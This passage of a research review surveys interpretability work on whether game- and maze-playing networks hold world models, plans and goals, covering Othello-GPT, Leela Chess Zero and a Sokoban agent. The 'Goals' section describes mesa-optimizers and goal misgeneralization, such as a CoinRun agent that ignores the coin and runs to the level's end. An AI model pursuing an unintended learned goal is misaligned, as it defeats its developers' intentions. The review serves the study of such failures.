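# Learned search, world models and goals in neural networks trained on games and mazes

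## What counts as search, a world model and a goal in a network, and how each is tested

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs score well on some measure, such as the share of moves it predicts correctly or the reward it collects in a game. The people who run the training choose the data and the measure, so they specify how the network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The trained network may keep a running record of the state of a game, work out moves in advance, or compare courses of action by some standard of its own. It may also do none of these and rely on a very large number of rules of thumb that happen to give good answers. Researchers can seldom tell which from the outputs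 alone. In mechanistic interpretability, they try to find out by examining the network's internal computation, and much of the detailed work on these questions uses networks trained on board games, mazes and puzzles.

### The networks, and why games suit the question

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built Othello-GPT for *Emergent World Representations*. It is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it predicts a legal next move from a list of the moves so far. It is not given the board or the rules. A transformer splits its input into units called tokens, which in Othello-GPT are the 60 squares where players can place a disc. It keeps one running vector, the residual stream, for each position in the sequence. Every layer reads that vector and adds to it, and components called attention heads carry information from one position to another. Li and colleagues generated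 the larger of their two training sets from random legal moves, so the version trained on it didn't have to learn strategy.

A policy network takes a state and outputs a probability for each possible action. The maze-solving agents in this literature use convolutional policy networks, which apply the same small blocks of weights at every place in a picture of the maze. A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. In a convolutional network, they are arranged in channels, which are grids with one value for each region of the maze or board. A feedforward network starts its computation afresh at each step, whereas a recurrent network carries some activations forward and can continue a computation over several moves. The main recurrent example here is an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them. Researchers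 trained it by model-free reinforcement learning, which uses reward alone and doesn't supply a model of how actions change the world.

Games suit this question because researchers can check their claims about a network against known answers. In Othello, a short program computes the colour of every disc after any sequence of moves. Collections of chess puzzles supply the best line of play for both sides, and a recorded Sokoban episode shows which way each box eventually went. Researchers can therefore score a claim such as "these activations encode the disc on E6" over thousands of positions. By contrast, someone who suspects that an activation in a language model stands for irony has no independent record of when a sentence is ironic. The rules of a game also determine what should follow from a change. If the disc on E6 were black instead of white, for example, a definite set of moves would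 become legal. Li and colleagues even tested this on 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach. The drawback is that games are a narrow set of tasks. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that chess may reward thinking ahead more than most tasks do.

### Search outside a network and search inside one

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program that uses search to play chess, shogi and Go. Programmers wrote this search as ordinary code outside the network, so no interpretability work is needed to establish that it is search. The network takes a position s and returns (**p**, v) = f(s), where **p** gives a probability for each move and v estimates the result of the game. A separate procedure, Monte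 Carlo tree search, calls the network repeatedly as it runs simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and steps forward through possible moves, favouring those that earlier simulations have seldom tried, that the network rates as probable, and that have led to positions of high estimated value. The program then picks its move by how often the simulations passed through each candidate. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second.

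The harder case arises from the way such networks learn. AlphaZero's training minimises

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²,

where z is the actual result of the game, **π** is the distribution over moves that the tree search produced, and the last term discourages large weights θ. The middle term rewards the network for matching the search. So over time the network comes to give in one forward pass, a single run from input to output, an approximation of what many simulations would have found. How it does so is an open matter. It might have learned patterns that tend to go with good moves, such as a knight that attacks two pieces at once. Or some of the looking ahead might now happen within the layers.

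Jenner and colleagues investigated the second possibility in Leela Chess Zero, a strong open chess engine of the AlphaZero type. They discarded the tree search and kept only the policy network, a transformer with one position for each of the 64 squares. Using one forward pass per move, this network reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Any search or look-ahead it does must happen inside the network. The same is true of the maze and Sokoban agents, which have no outside search procedure.

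### World models, plans, look-ahead and search

A world model, in the sense used from here on, is a set of internal states that track the state or rules of an environment and that the network uses to choose its outputs. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the tracking part an exact form. Call the world W, and let α be the process that turns the world into input data. Cut the network in two at some layer. The first half, f₁, turns the data into activations, and the second half, f₂, turns the activations into an output. Let φ be a simple function that maps the world to a simplified picture of it. The activations contain a world model if some simple function g recovers the same picture from them:

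φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

In Othello, the world is the game in progress, the data is the list of moves, and the picture is the colour of each tile. The function g computes these colours from the activations.

The definition requires g to be simple. If g could be any function, it could compute the board from a list of moves itself, and its success would reveal nothing about the network. The model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function reads the same picture directly from the input. In Othello, whether a tile has a disc on it is a linear function of the move list, because a player has either moved there or not, so finding occupancy in the activations would prove little. The disc's colour depends on every later capture, so it is not a linear function of the move list. The model counts as *emergent* only if no equally simple function reads the picture from the output. A network trained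 to print the board would fail this condition, and finding a board in its activations would be unsurprising.

Finally, the model must be *causal*, meaning that the internal picture determines some aspect of what the network does. The definition doesn't cover the effects of actions, so a network can have a world model in this sense without containing any information about what would happen if a player moved to E6. An agent that plans also needs at least some of that information.

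*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) gives the most careful definitions for plans. A plan is a sequence of future actions, and a network *causally represents* a plan if a simple model m, such as a linear classifier, meets two conditions. First, given the network's present activations z and a hypothetical future state s, m predicts with fair accuracy the action the agent will take there, a ≈ m(z, s). Second, when someone alters z, the prediction and the agent's later action change together. The second condition is needed to show that the agent acts on the plan that m reads from z.

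In the same paper, a search algorithm generates several possible plans, whole or partial, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. A driver who follows memorised directions has a plan but has not searched for it. Look-ahead falls between the two and means using information about possible future moves to choose the present one. A chess player who checks that a sacrifice leads to mate has looked ahead along one line. A player who then works through a second candidate and picks the better of the two has searched. Jenner and colleagues claim that Leela's network looks ahead, but say they did not test whether it compares lines.

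Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, define planning without requiring the agent to have an explicit model of its environment. Earlier definitions in reinforcement learning assumed such a model, which model-free agents lack by construction. For Bush and colleagues, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is guided by them when it acts. They accept avoiding or improving bad plans as evidence of evaluation. An agent that has only one plan at a time and keeps repairing it could meet this standard without searching as Taufeeque and colleagues define it. This difference in definitions explains some of the apparent disagreement over whether the Sokoban agent searches, although part of it concerns the evidence.

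### Goals

Everyday language about goals is too loose for these networks. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) proposed stricter terms in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Their counterexample is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably but runs no search; its designer did the optimizing. Training is also an optimizer, since it searches through possible weights. If the trained network is itself an optimizer, they call it a *mesa-optimizer* (from the Greek for "below") and call the objective it pursues its *mesa-objective*.

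The mesa-objective is whatever objective led to good performance in training, rather than one a programmer wrote, and it may differ from the intended objective outside training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward there. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the two objectives lead to different places, and the training record does not determine which one the agent will follow.

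*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates failures of this kind in real agents. One agent learned CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The paper uses the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where an agent stays competent in situations unlike training but pursues an unintended goal. An agent that stumbles about in a new level shows a failure of capability instead.

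Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization formally by comparing two explanations of the agent's path. The first is that the agent pursues some reward function, averaged over many candidate functions, and the second is that it is a device with no objective. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward and the first explanation fits its path better. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning and also requires that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting.

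Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's *behavioural objective*, the goal it appears to pursue, from its *mesa-objective*, which it must use in an internal search. The CoinRun agent has a behavioural objective, roughly "go right". This is an interpretation, since the agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of each level, and Langosco and colleagues ran extra experiments to help decide between the two readings. Watching the agent play cannot show whether it internally represents "right" as a target and weighs actions against it. Goal misgeneralization is therefore possible without mesa-optimization, and demonstrating goal misgeneralization is weak evidence for mesa-optimization. Researchers still dispute whether any game-playing network meets the full definition of a mesa-optimizer.

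### Tests of behaviour

Watching what a network does is the easiest test and the least informative about mechanism. It can show that the network is competent, and sometimes that it behaves as if it plans. The Sokoban agent, for example, solves more levels if researchers let it run for a few extra steps before its first move, as one would expect of something that plans. Bush and colleagues call this only planning-like, because other mechanisms might produce it. Even perfect performance does not show that a network has a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that a program could predict every board of noughts and crosses from a table of move sequences, and few people would say that the table contains a model of the game.

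### Probes, and why a readable fact may be an idle one

The standard way to examine a network's internal representations is to train a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, describes a probe as a classifier trained to predict some property from a model's representations. A researcher runs the network on many positions without changing its weights, stores the activations, labels each position with the fact of interest, and trains the probe to predict the label from the activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If it predicts well on new positions, the activations contain the fact in an accessible form.

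A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline, because a large probe may learn the task by itself. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) traces this concern through earlier work. Researchers therefore prefer small probes. Bush and colleagues, whose smallest probe had 160 parameters, also trained the same kind of probe on the raw picture of the Sokoban board to see how much of the answer was already there. Another common control is a copy of the network with random weights. Jenner and colleagues' probe for the best move two turns ahead in chess puzzles was right 92% of the time on the trained network and 15% on a random one, so the probe alone cannot account for its accuracy on the trained network.

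No baseline can exclude the possibility that the network doesn't use the fact a probe recovers. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For some networks, they chose training data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with any decision. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences about as well from these networks as from networks trained on ordinary data. For the simplest design, accuracy was 82.2% against 82.4%, where guessing gives 50%. Most of the information came from pretrained word vectors. When the networks learned their word vectors from scratch, accuracy fell to about 60%, which is still above chance.

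A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, because a layer has hundreds of dimensions and later layers may respond to only some of them. Suppose the activations fall into two blocks, the first contains a perfect representation of the board, and everything downstream takes its input only from the second. A probe on the whole layer will find the board, but erasing that representation would not change the network's output.

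Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on the Sokoban agent to predict the direction in which the agent would later leave each square. It scored 72.3 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines how often the probe's positive predictions are right with how many of the true cases it finds. But changing the activations so that the probe gave a different direction changed the agent's move accordingly only 7.1% of the time. A probe for the directions of the boxes scored 86.4, and the same kind of change to the activations worked 49.3% of the time. The box probe evidently captured much more of what drives the agent's behaviour.

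Probe accuracy and causal effect can differ in either direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image networks that count objects. It reports that a probe reads the count well from some last-layer activations, although replacing them has no effect. In middle layers, probes recover little of the count, but replacing activations flips the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) finds that many of the features a probe relies on in a language model are readouts of the model's state and do not drive its answer.

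Another difficulty in testing for planning is that information that predicts the future may be in the activations because it helps with the present output. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) raises this problem for stories, and it applies equally to moves. If a position makes both the next move and the one after it nearly inevitable, the features that select the first will also predict the second, even if the network does not look ahead.

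### Patching and ablation

Activation patching tests whether a network's output depends on a particular part of the network. The researcher uses a clean input and a corrupted one that differs in a small but important way, such as one extra pawn. They run the network on the corrupted input and store the activations. Then they run it on the clean input, substitute the stored values at one chosen place, and let the rest of the computation continue as usual. If the output changes a lot, that place held information that distinguishes the two inputs and affects the output.

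Researchers usually report results of this kind in log odds. The log odds of a move with probability q are the natural logarithm of its odds, q/(1 − q), so a move with a 50% probability has log odds of 0. In Leela's network, patching the square where a piece will land two turns later lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average at the tenth layer. That drop would reduce a probability of 50% to about 13%, since the new odds would be e⁻¹·⁸⁸ ≈ 0.15, but would reduce a probability of 99% only to about 94%. A change in log odds therefore measures how strongly an intervention favors or disfavors a move, whatever the move's initial probability.

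The results of patching depend on how the input is corrupted. If the two inputs differ greatly, activations differ in nearly every part of the network, and patching can't single out the parts that matter. Jenner and colleagues searched for small changes to the input that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker network's, since these were likely to involve more than surface patterns. Patching also doesn't show what information a part of the network carries. The part may matter because it stores a future move or because it relays an intermediate signal, and finding out which requires a probe or a closer study of the mechanism.

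Ablation removes part of the computation, usually by setting it to zero, and tests what the network cannot do without it. Zeros may be unlike the values that occur in training, so the removal may disrupt the network generally rather than only the function being tested. Good experiments therefore use gentler removals and compare the effect with that of removing other parts of similar size. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, did both with the Sokoban agent. They erased only what chosen channels had carried over from earlier steps, and let the network recompute the rest from the current board. Erasing this from the 59 channels they believed held the plan cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. The drop was 10.5% for the other 37 channels and 41.3% for a random 37 of the supposed plan channels, so the number of channels does not explain the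 difference.

### Direct edits

An edit replaces the old fact with a particular new one. This test is the hardest so far to pass by accident, because the output should change to what would be right if the new fact were true. Li and colleagues altered Othello-GPT's activations until their probe decoded a black disc in place of a white one. They could then check the network's new predictions against the legal moves on the altered board.

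Many edits work by adding a direction to the activations. A direction that changes behaviour in this way, without retraining, is a steering vector. Taufeeque and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, calculate how much of it to add. Let h be the activations, p the probe's weights for the chosen fact, and a the reading that the probe should give. The present reading is h·p, the sum of the products of matching entries. The smallest change to h that brings the reading up to a is

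h' = h + (p/|p|²) · max(0, a − h·p).

For example, with two activations h = (1, 0), p = (3, 4) and a target of a = 8, the reading is 1×3 + 0×4 = 3, which is 5 short. The squared length |p|² is 9 + 16 = 25, so the edit adds 5/25 = 0.2 of p, or (0.6, 0.8). This gives h' = (1.6, 0.8), whose reading is 4.8 + 3.2 = 8, the target. If the reading had already been 8 or more, the max term would be zero and h would not change. Adding all of p would have given (4, 4) and a reading of 28, a far larger change than the test requires.

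Taufeeque and colleagues found that high target values could make the agent act at random, while low ones did nothing. A failed edit does not necessarily mean that the network ignores the information, because the probe may be at fault. Probe-based edits to the agent's own direction succeeded 7.1% of the time. On a more lenient count, which accepts a change to any alternative direction, they succeeded 20.7% of the time, and the rate rose to 53.2% when the 2025 study edited channels directly instead of using the probe. The probe had been giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the relevant ones.

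Edits to the Sokoban channels that hold the next action work 99.7% of the time, the highest rate of all, but they are no evidence of planning because those channels sit just before the output. To support a claim about plans, an edit must change a representation of something several moves ahead.

### Reading the weights

All of these tests sample the network's behaviour on chosen inputs. The weights are the same for every input, so an explanation based on them can in principle cover positions that nobody has tried. If a block of weights takes the "push right" activity on one square and increases the same activity on the next square to the right, the researcher has found part of the procedure that lengthens a path, and can predict the effect of deleting or strengthening that block. Taufeeque and colleagues found blocks of this kind in the Sokoban agent. Such findings are the strongest evidence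 available for a claim about an algorithm, but they are slow to obtain. The team labelled the agent's 96 channels by manual inspection, could give no clear meaning to 21 of them, and describe the result as a partial reverse-engineering of a network with about 1.3 million parameters.

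## Board states inside transformers trained on Othello and chess moves

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board that starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. Black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so to tell from a list of moves whether a late move is legal, one has to replay the game or find a substitute for replaying it.

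Li and colleagues gave Othello-GPT only the list of moves in each game. The network has eight layers, each with eight attention heads, and a residual stream of 512 numbers at each position. Each of the 60 move tokens began training as a random vector, so nothing in the input indicated that C4 and B4 are neighbours. One copy of the network learned from championship games, of which the team collected about 140,000 from two websites. Another learned from 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves.

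On games outside the training data, the copy trained on synthetic games gave an illegal move as its top prediction 0.01% of the time. The rate was 5.17% for the copy trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games that never opened with C5, one of black's four possible first moves. Its error rate was 0.02%.

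Checking only whether a network's top prediction is legal is a lenient test, because the network can rank a legal move first and still give some probability to illegal ones. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) measured the total probability that Othello-GPT, a network with 25.3 million parameters, assigns to illegal moves. The total was low for most of the game but reached 7.1% by the 58th move, when the board is nearly full.

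### Reading the board with probes

A program that replayed the game would store the colour of every disc. To find out whether Othello-GPT does something similar, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations after a chosen layer. Linear probes did badly. The team then tried a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer,

softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)),

where x is the vector of activations and W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns the three final scores into probabilities. The ReLU step lets the probe respond to combinations of activations, which a weighted sum cannot do. These are the lowest error rates that each kind of probe reached at any layer:

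| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Always guessing "empty" gives an error rate of about 47%. The nonlinear probe hardly improves on the linear one on the untrained network, but it cuts the error rate from 20.4% to 1.7% on the network trained on synthetic games. Training must have added much information about the board, in a form that a linear probe for black and white cannot decode.

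### Editing the board

Li and colleagues then changed the stored board and checked the network's next prediction. Suppose the network has processed a game that leads to board B, and let B′ be the same board with one disc's colour reversed. The edit repeatedly applies

x′ ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x,

where p is the nonlinear probe, L measures how far the probe's output is from B′, and α is a step size. Each step moves the activations in the direction that most quickly brings the probe's reading closer to B′. The weights of the probe and the network stay fixed.

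Editing a single layer was not enough. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the disc on C4 at the fifth layer, but by the next layer the probe's output was the original colour again. Later layers also use information from earlier positions and layers, which the edit hadn't changed. They therefore edited the last position in the sequence at one layer, computed the next layer, edited that too, and continued to the top layer. Starting at the fourth layer worked best.

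They scored each edit by taking as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on B′, then adding the number of illegal moves among them to the number of legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 boards that can arise in play, the edit reduced the average number of errors, scored against B′, from 2.68 to 0.12 per board. Over 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

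The impossible boards are more persuasive evidence because no sequence of moves in the training data leads to them. The network therefore cannot have memorized the right answers from particular games. Its later layers must compute legal moves from the states of individual squares, in a way that works for new combinations.

Li and colleagues used the same edits to find which squares matter for a given prediction, changing each square in turn and recording how much the probability of the top move fell. In the network trained on synthetic games, the important squares were almost always those that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares mattered too, as expected from training on games between people who were trying to win.

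### "Mine" and "yours"

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that a nonlinear probe might itself have computed the board. The untrained control shows that the probe can't do this from just any record of the moves, but the trained network might have computed only part of the board, and the probe might have computed the rest.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They used the network that Li and colleagues had trained on synthetic games, but changed the labels, marking each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe was almost perfect.

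One opening move shows how the two labellings differ. In the usual starting position, white has D4 and E5, and black has D5 and E4. (Li and colleagues list opening moves for the mirror image of this position, but the argument is the same.) When black plays D3, the white disc on D4 lies between black discs on D3 and D5, so it turns black. White moves next.

| Square | Colour before D3 | Label before (black to move) | Colour after D3 | Label after (white to move) |
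|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | empty | empty | black | yours |
| D4 | white | yours | black | yours |
| D5 | black | mine | black | yours |
| E4 | black | mine | black | yours |
| E5 | white | yours | white | mine |

Only the disc on D4 changes colour, and it keeps its label. The labels on D5, E4 and E5 change. If white now plays E3 and flips E4, the labels on the other discs change again, and D4 becomes "mine" without being flipped.

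Converting one labelling into the other is easy, but it requires a nonlinear function. Let m be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours". Let p be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then c = m × p, where +1 means black and −1 means white. After D3, for example, the disc on E5 has m = +1 and p = −1, so c = −1, which is white.

A linear probe cannot compute a disc's color from m, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and p, which is +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Such a probe computes a score am + bp + k, which should be positive for black and negative for white. A disc is black when m and p are equal. The two possible scores are then a + b + k and −a − b + k, which add up to 2k, so k must be positive. A disc is white when m and p have opposite signs. Those two scores also add up to 2k, so k would have to be negative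 as well, which is impossible. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product mp, which explains why the nonlinear probes could read black and white from a network that stores "mine" and "yours".

The relative labels also simplify the network's task, because the same rule for legal moves works for both players. An empty square is a legal move if an unbroken line of "yours" discs connects it to a "mine" disc. With black and white labels, the network would need one version of the rule for black's moves and another for white's.

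The linear probes of Nanda and colleagues were right about 75% of the time at best when they classified squares as black, white or empty, but 99.6% of the time when the classes were mine, yours and empty. This is slightly above the 98.7% accuracy of the nonlinear probe for colours. Choosing the most common state of each square at each point in the game gives 61.8%.

Nanda and colleagues also simplified the edits. They added one direction to the residual stream at each layer, x′ = x + αp_d, where p_d is the linear probe's direction for the desired state. The older method took many small steps guided by a nonlinear probe. When they reversed the ownership of a disc, the network made 0.10 errors per board, compared with 0.12 using the older method and 2.72 with no edit. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 with no edit. The probe's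 weights would be unlikely to work so well as edits if the probe itself were computing the board state.

They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. Subtracting it for one of those discs, to make the network continue as if the disc had not flipped, lowered the errors from 1.69 to 0.49. This edit is less precise than the others, but it shows that the network stores changes to the board as well as the board itself.

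Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same labelling in an eight-layer network they trained. Their linear probes reached 99.5% accuracy with the labels mine and yours, but never passed 76% with black and white. They also trained smaller networks, and about 95% of the moves made by the smallest, which had one layer and one attention head, were legal. Linear probes could read the board from one-layer networks, but editing the board representation did not have the expected effect on their moves, so an accurate probe alone may not show that a network uses the board to choose moves. A network with four layers and one head did respond to the edits.

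Even in the eight-layer network, the edits worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, even though the probes were close to their most accurate there. By then the network has probably already used the board to choose its moves, leaving a copy that no longer affects the output.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether the network stores each square separately or uses a common scheme. Ordinary linear probes use 192 unrelated directions, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares. Their probe learns one vector r_s for each square s and one vector f_c for each state c. It converts the activations into a matrix B and scores the claim "square s is in state c" as r_sᵀBf_c. This probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582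 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary probes. Two dimensions were enough to encode the state, one for whether the square is empty and the other for whose disc is on it. Edits to the activations based on this probe left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. The network apparently encodes "mine" and "yours" in much the same way on every square.

### How much the moves already give away

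An accuracy of 99% is less impressive if most squares are easy to classify. Many squares are empty, and many discs still have their original colour. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how accurately squares can be classified without working out any flips. For the main comparison, Garg trained classifiers on a summary of the moves alone, without any of the network's activations. The summary records whether a player has placed a disc on a square, which player it was, and how many moves ago. This amounts to the board as it would be if discs never changed colour. The best classifier labelled about 80% of squares correctly, compared with 46% for guessing the most common state.

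Garg calls this 80% the floor. The ceiling is 100%, because the moves determine the board completely. The share of the remaining gap that a probe closes is

U = (probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor).

If U is zero or less, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the network keeps track of flips. Garg trained new probes on the original Othello-GPT and obtained these results:

| Labels | Probe | Probe accuracy | Floor | Share of the gap, U |
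|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | linear | 74% | 80% | −30% |
| Black, white, empty | nonlinear | 89% | 80% | 45% |
| Mine, yours, empty | linear | 99% | 81% | 92% |

Nanda and colleagues give the best-supported version of the claim that the network stores the board. They label each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, and with these labels a linear probe can recover nearly everything that depends on flips. The linear probe for black and white provides no evidence that the network stores the board, and Li and colleagues had already considered it a failure.

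The result for the nonlinear probe, on which the original claim rested, is harder to interpret. Garg trained the probe on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the earlier work, and regards its accuracies as lower bounds. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe was 98.3% accurate, which would give U = 0.183/0.20, or about 92%, against a floor of 80%, though they used different test games. The 45% therefore probably reflects Garg's smaller training set more than the network itself.

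The floor also depends on what the summary may include. Adding a rough estimate of which discs had flipped would raise the floor and lower every U. The evidence that the network uses the board still comes from the edits.

### Other networks and other rules

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. All are transformers. BART, T5 and Flan-T5 use separate stacks of layers for input and output, and the largest models have seven billion parameters. When trained on all the synthetic games, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. With only 2,000 of those games, the error rates ranged from 34% to 77%. Earlier training on ordinary text usually did not help and often made the results worse.

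Yuan and Søgaard also had the models predict two moves in a row. Models trained on all the synthetic games had error rates between 2.8% and 6.2%. Those trained on the much smaller set of championship games had error rates between 22% and 37%, so they had learned the rules far less reliably.

Yuan and Søgaard looked for internal evidence by comparing the models with each other instead of with the board. They ran two models on the same games and learned a linear map from the final activations of one to those of the other. They then measured how closely the mapped activations agreed in direction with the second model's. For the synthetic games, the average similarity was between 74% and 93% when they fitted the map on matching positions. They consider this considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes.

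The paper shows that many kinds of transformer can learn to make legal moves, but its evidence about what they store is weaker and less direct than a probe together with an edit. Two networks that process the same list of moves may have similar activations because both store the moves, even if neither works out the board. The models in this comparison had also trained on only 20,000 games. At that stage, between 24% and 38% of their top moves in synthetic games were illegal, so high similarity evidently does not require the models to represent the board accurately.

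*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained transformers on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant. In one variant, a move flips only the outermost two discs of a trapped line. In another, trapped discs disappear from the board. The researchers used the probe directions for ordinary Othello to edit the network's stored board during games of the variant. These edits worked nearly as well as edits with the variant's own probes, so the network had not built a separate board for each game.

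A third variant kept the rules of Othello but scrambled which token stands for which square. The probe directions with and without the scrambling had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. After Chawla and colleagues rotated one set of directions to fit the other, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions fitted the same way. The network had evidently learned the same arrangement of squares from two different sets of symbols.

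### Chess from transcripts

The clearest Othello results come from networks trained on random games. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports that the same methods worked poorly on the Othello network trained on human games. Karvonen suspected that there were too few human games to train on and turned to chess, where billions are available online.

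Karvonen trained two transformers on 16 million human games from Lichess, one with eight layers and 25 million parameters and the other with 16 layers and 50 million. The input was the written record of a game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", which the networks predicted one character at a time. Unlike Leela's network, they did not receive the board position as input, so they had to learn from text alone that "Nf3" moves a knight, and which knight it moves.

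The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It scored 64% against the chess engine Stockfish at its weakest setting, rated roughly 1300. Karvonen also checked 100 of the games for copying. By the tenth turn, every game had reached a sequence of moves that was not in the training data.

A probe for chess has to distinguish 13 states, since a square can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece belonging to either player. Karvonen used the relative labels from Othello and trained separate linear probes for positions after white's moves and after black's. The best probe on the larger network classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 74.7% for a probe on an untrained network of the same size. As in Othello, probes worked best some way before the output, at the sixth of eight layers in the smaller network and the twelfth of 16 in the larger one.

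To test whether the networks use this board, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the residual stream, leaving the written record of the game unchanged. If the edit worked, the network should choose moves that would be legal without the piece. Across 5,000 positions, the share of such moves rose from 40.5% to 92.0% in the larger network and from 41.0% to 90.4% in the smaller one.

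An edit that merely discouraged moving the deleted piece would also have produced part of this gain, because most of the failures before the edit were attempts to move that piece. But this edit also led the network to play moves that required the piece's square to be empty. After the edit, 92.0% of the larger network's moves were legal with the piece gone, but only 85.4% were legal on the real board. At least 6.6% of the moves were therefore legal only if the piece was missing, such as a queen moving to the square that a pawn still occupied. Before the edit, almost none of the network's moves were illegal on the real board.

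The chess edits were still less precise than the edits in Othello. Deleting one pawn made the probe's readings of other pawns less distinct. When Karvonen edited only one layer of the smaller network, the success rate ranged from 7.7% at the first layer to 85.5% at the fifth. Choosing the best edit strength for each position separately raised the success rate to about 98%, so much of the error came from edits that were too strong or too weak.

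### An estimate of the players' skill

Moves in human games depend on who is playing as well as on the rules, so a network trained on them can predict moves better if it distinguishes strong players from weak ones. Random games offer nothing to learn beyond the rules. Karvonen trained a linear probe to classify white's rating as below 1550 or above 2050, using positions between turns 25 and 35. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network and 69.3% of the time on an untrained one. A good deal about skill could therefore be detected without training the network, but training made more of it detectable.

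Karvonen then averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games between strong players and 2,000 between weak ones, and used the difference as a steering vector. Subtracting the vector reduced the larger network's score against Stockfish from 69.6% to 11.9%. Adding it raised the score only slightly, to 72.3%.

Steering had a much larger effect when each game began with 20 random moves. The larger network then scored only 16.7% without steering and 43.2% with the skill vector added. Karvonen explains that random moves resemble weak play, so the network goes on to predict weak moves. The skill probe supports this explanation, since it classified 99.4% of such games as low-skilled.

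This matters for any claim that the network has a goal, because a network trying to win would have no reason to play below its ability after a bad opening. This network was trained to predict the moves people played, including their mistakes. It evidently had the ability to play better, but whether it did depended on what it inferred about the players.

### Legal games that lead to illegal moves

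*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) is the most serious challenge to the chess results. Balogh and Jelasity call a network sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves. To look for exceptions, they had an opponent play white against the network. At each turn, the opponent picked the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

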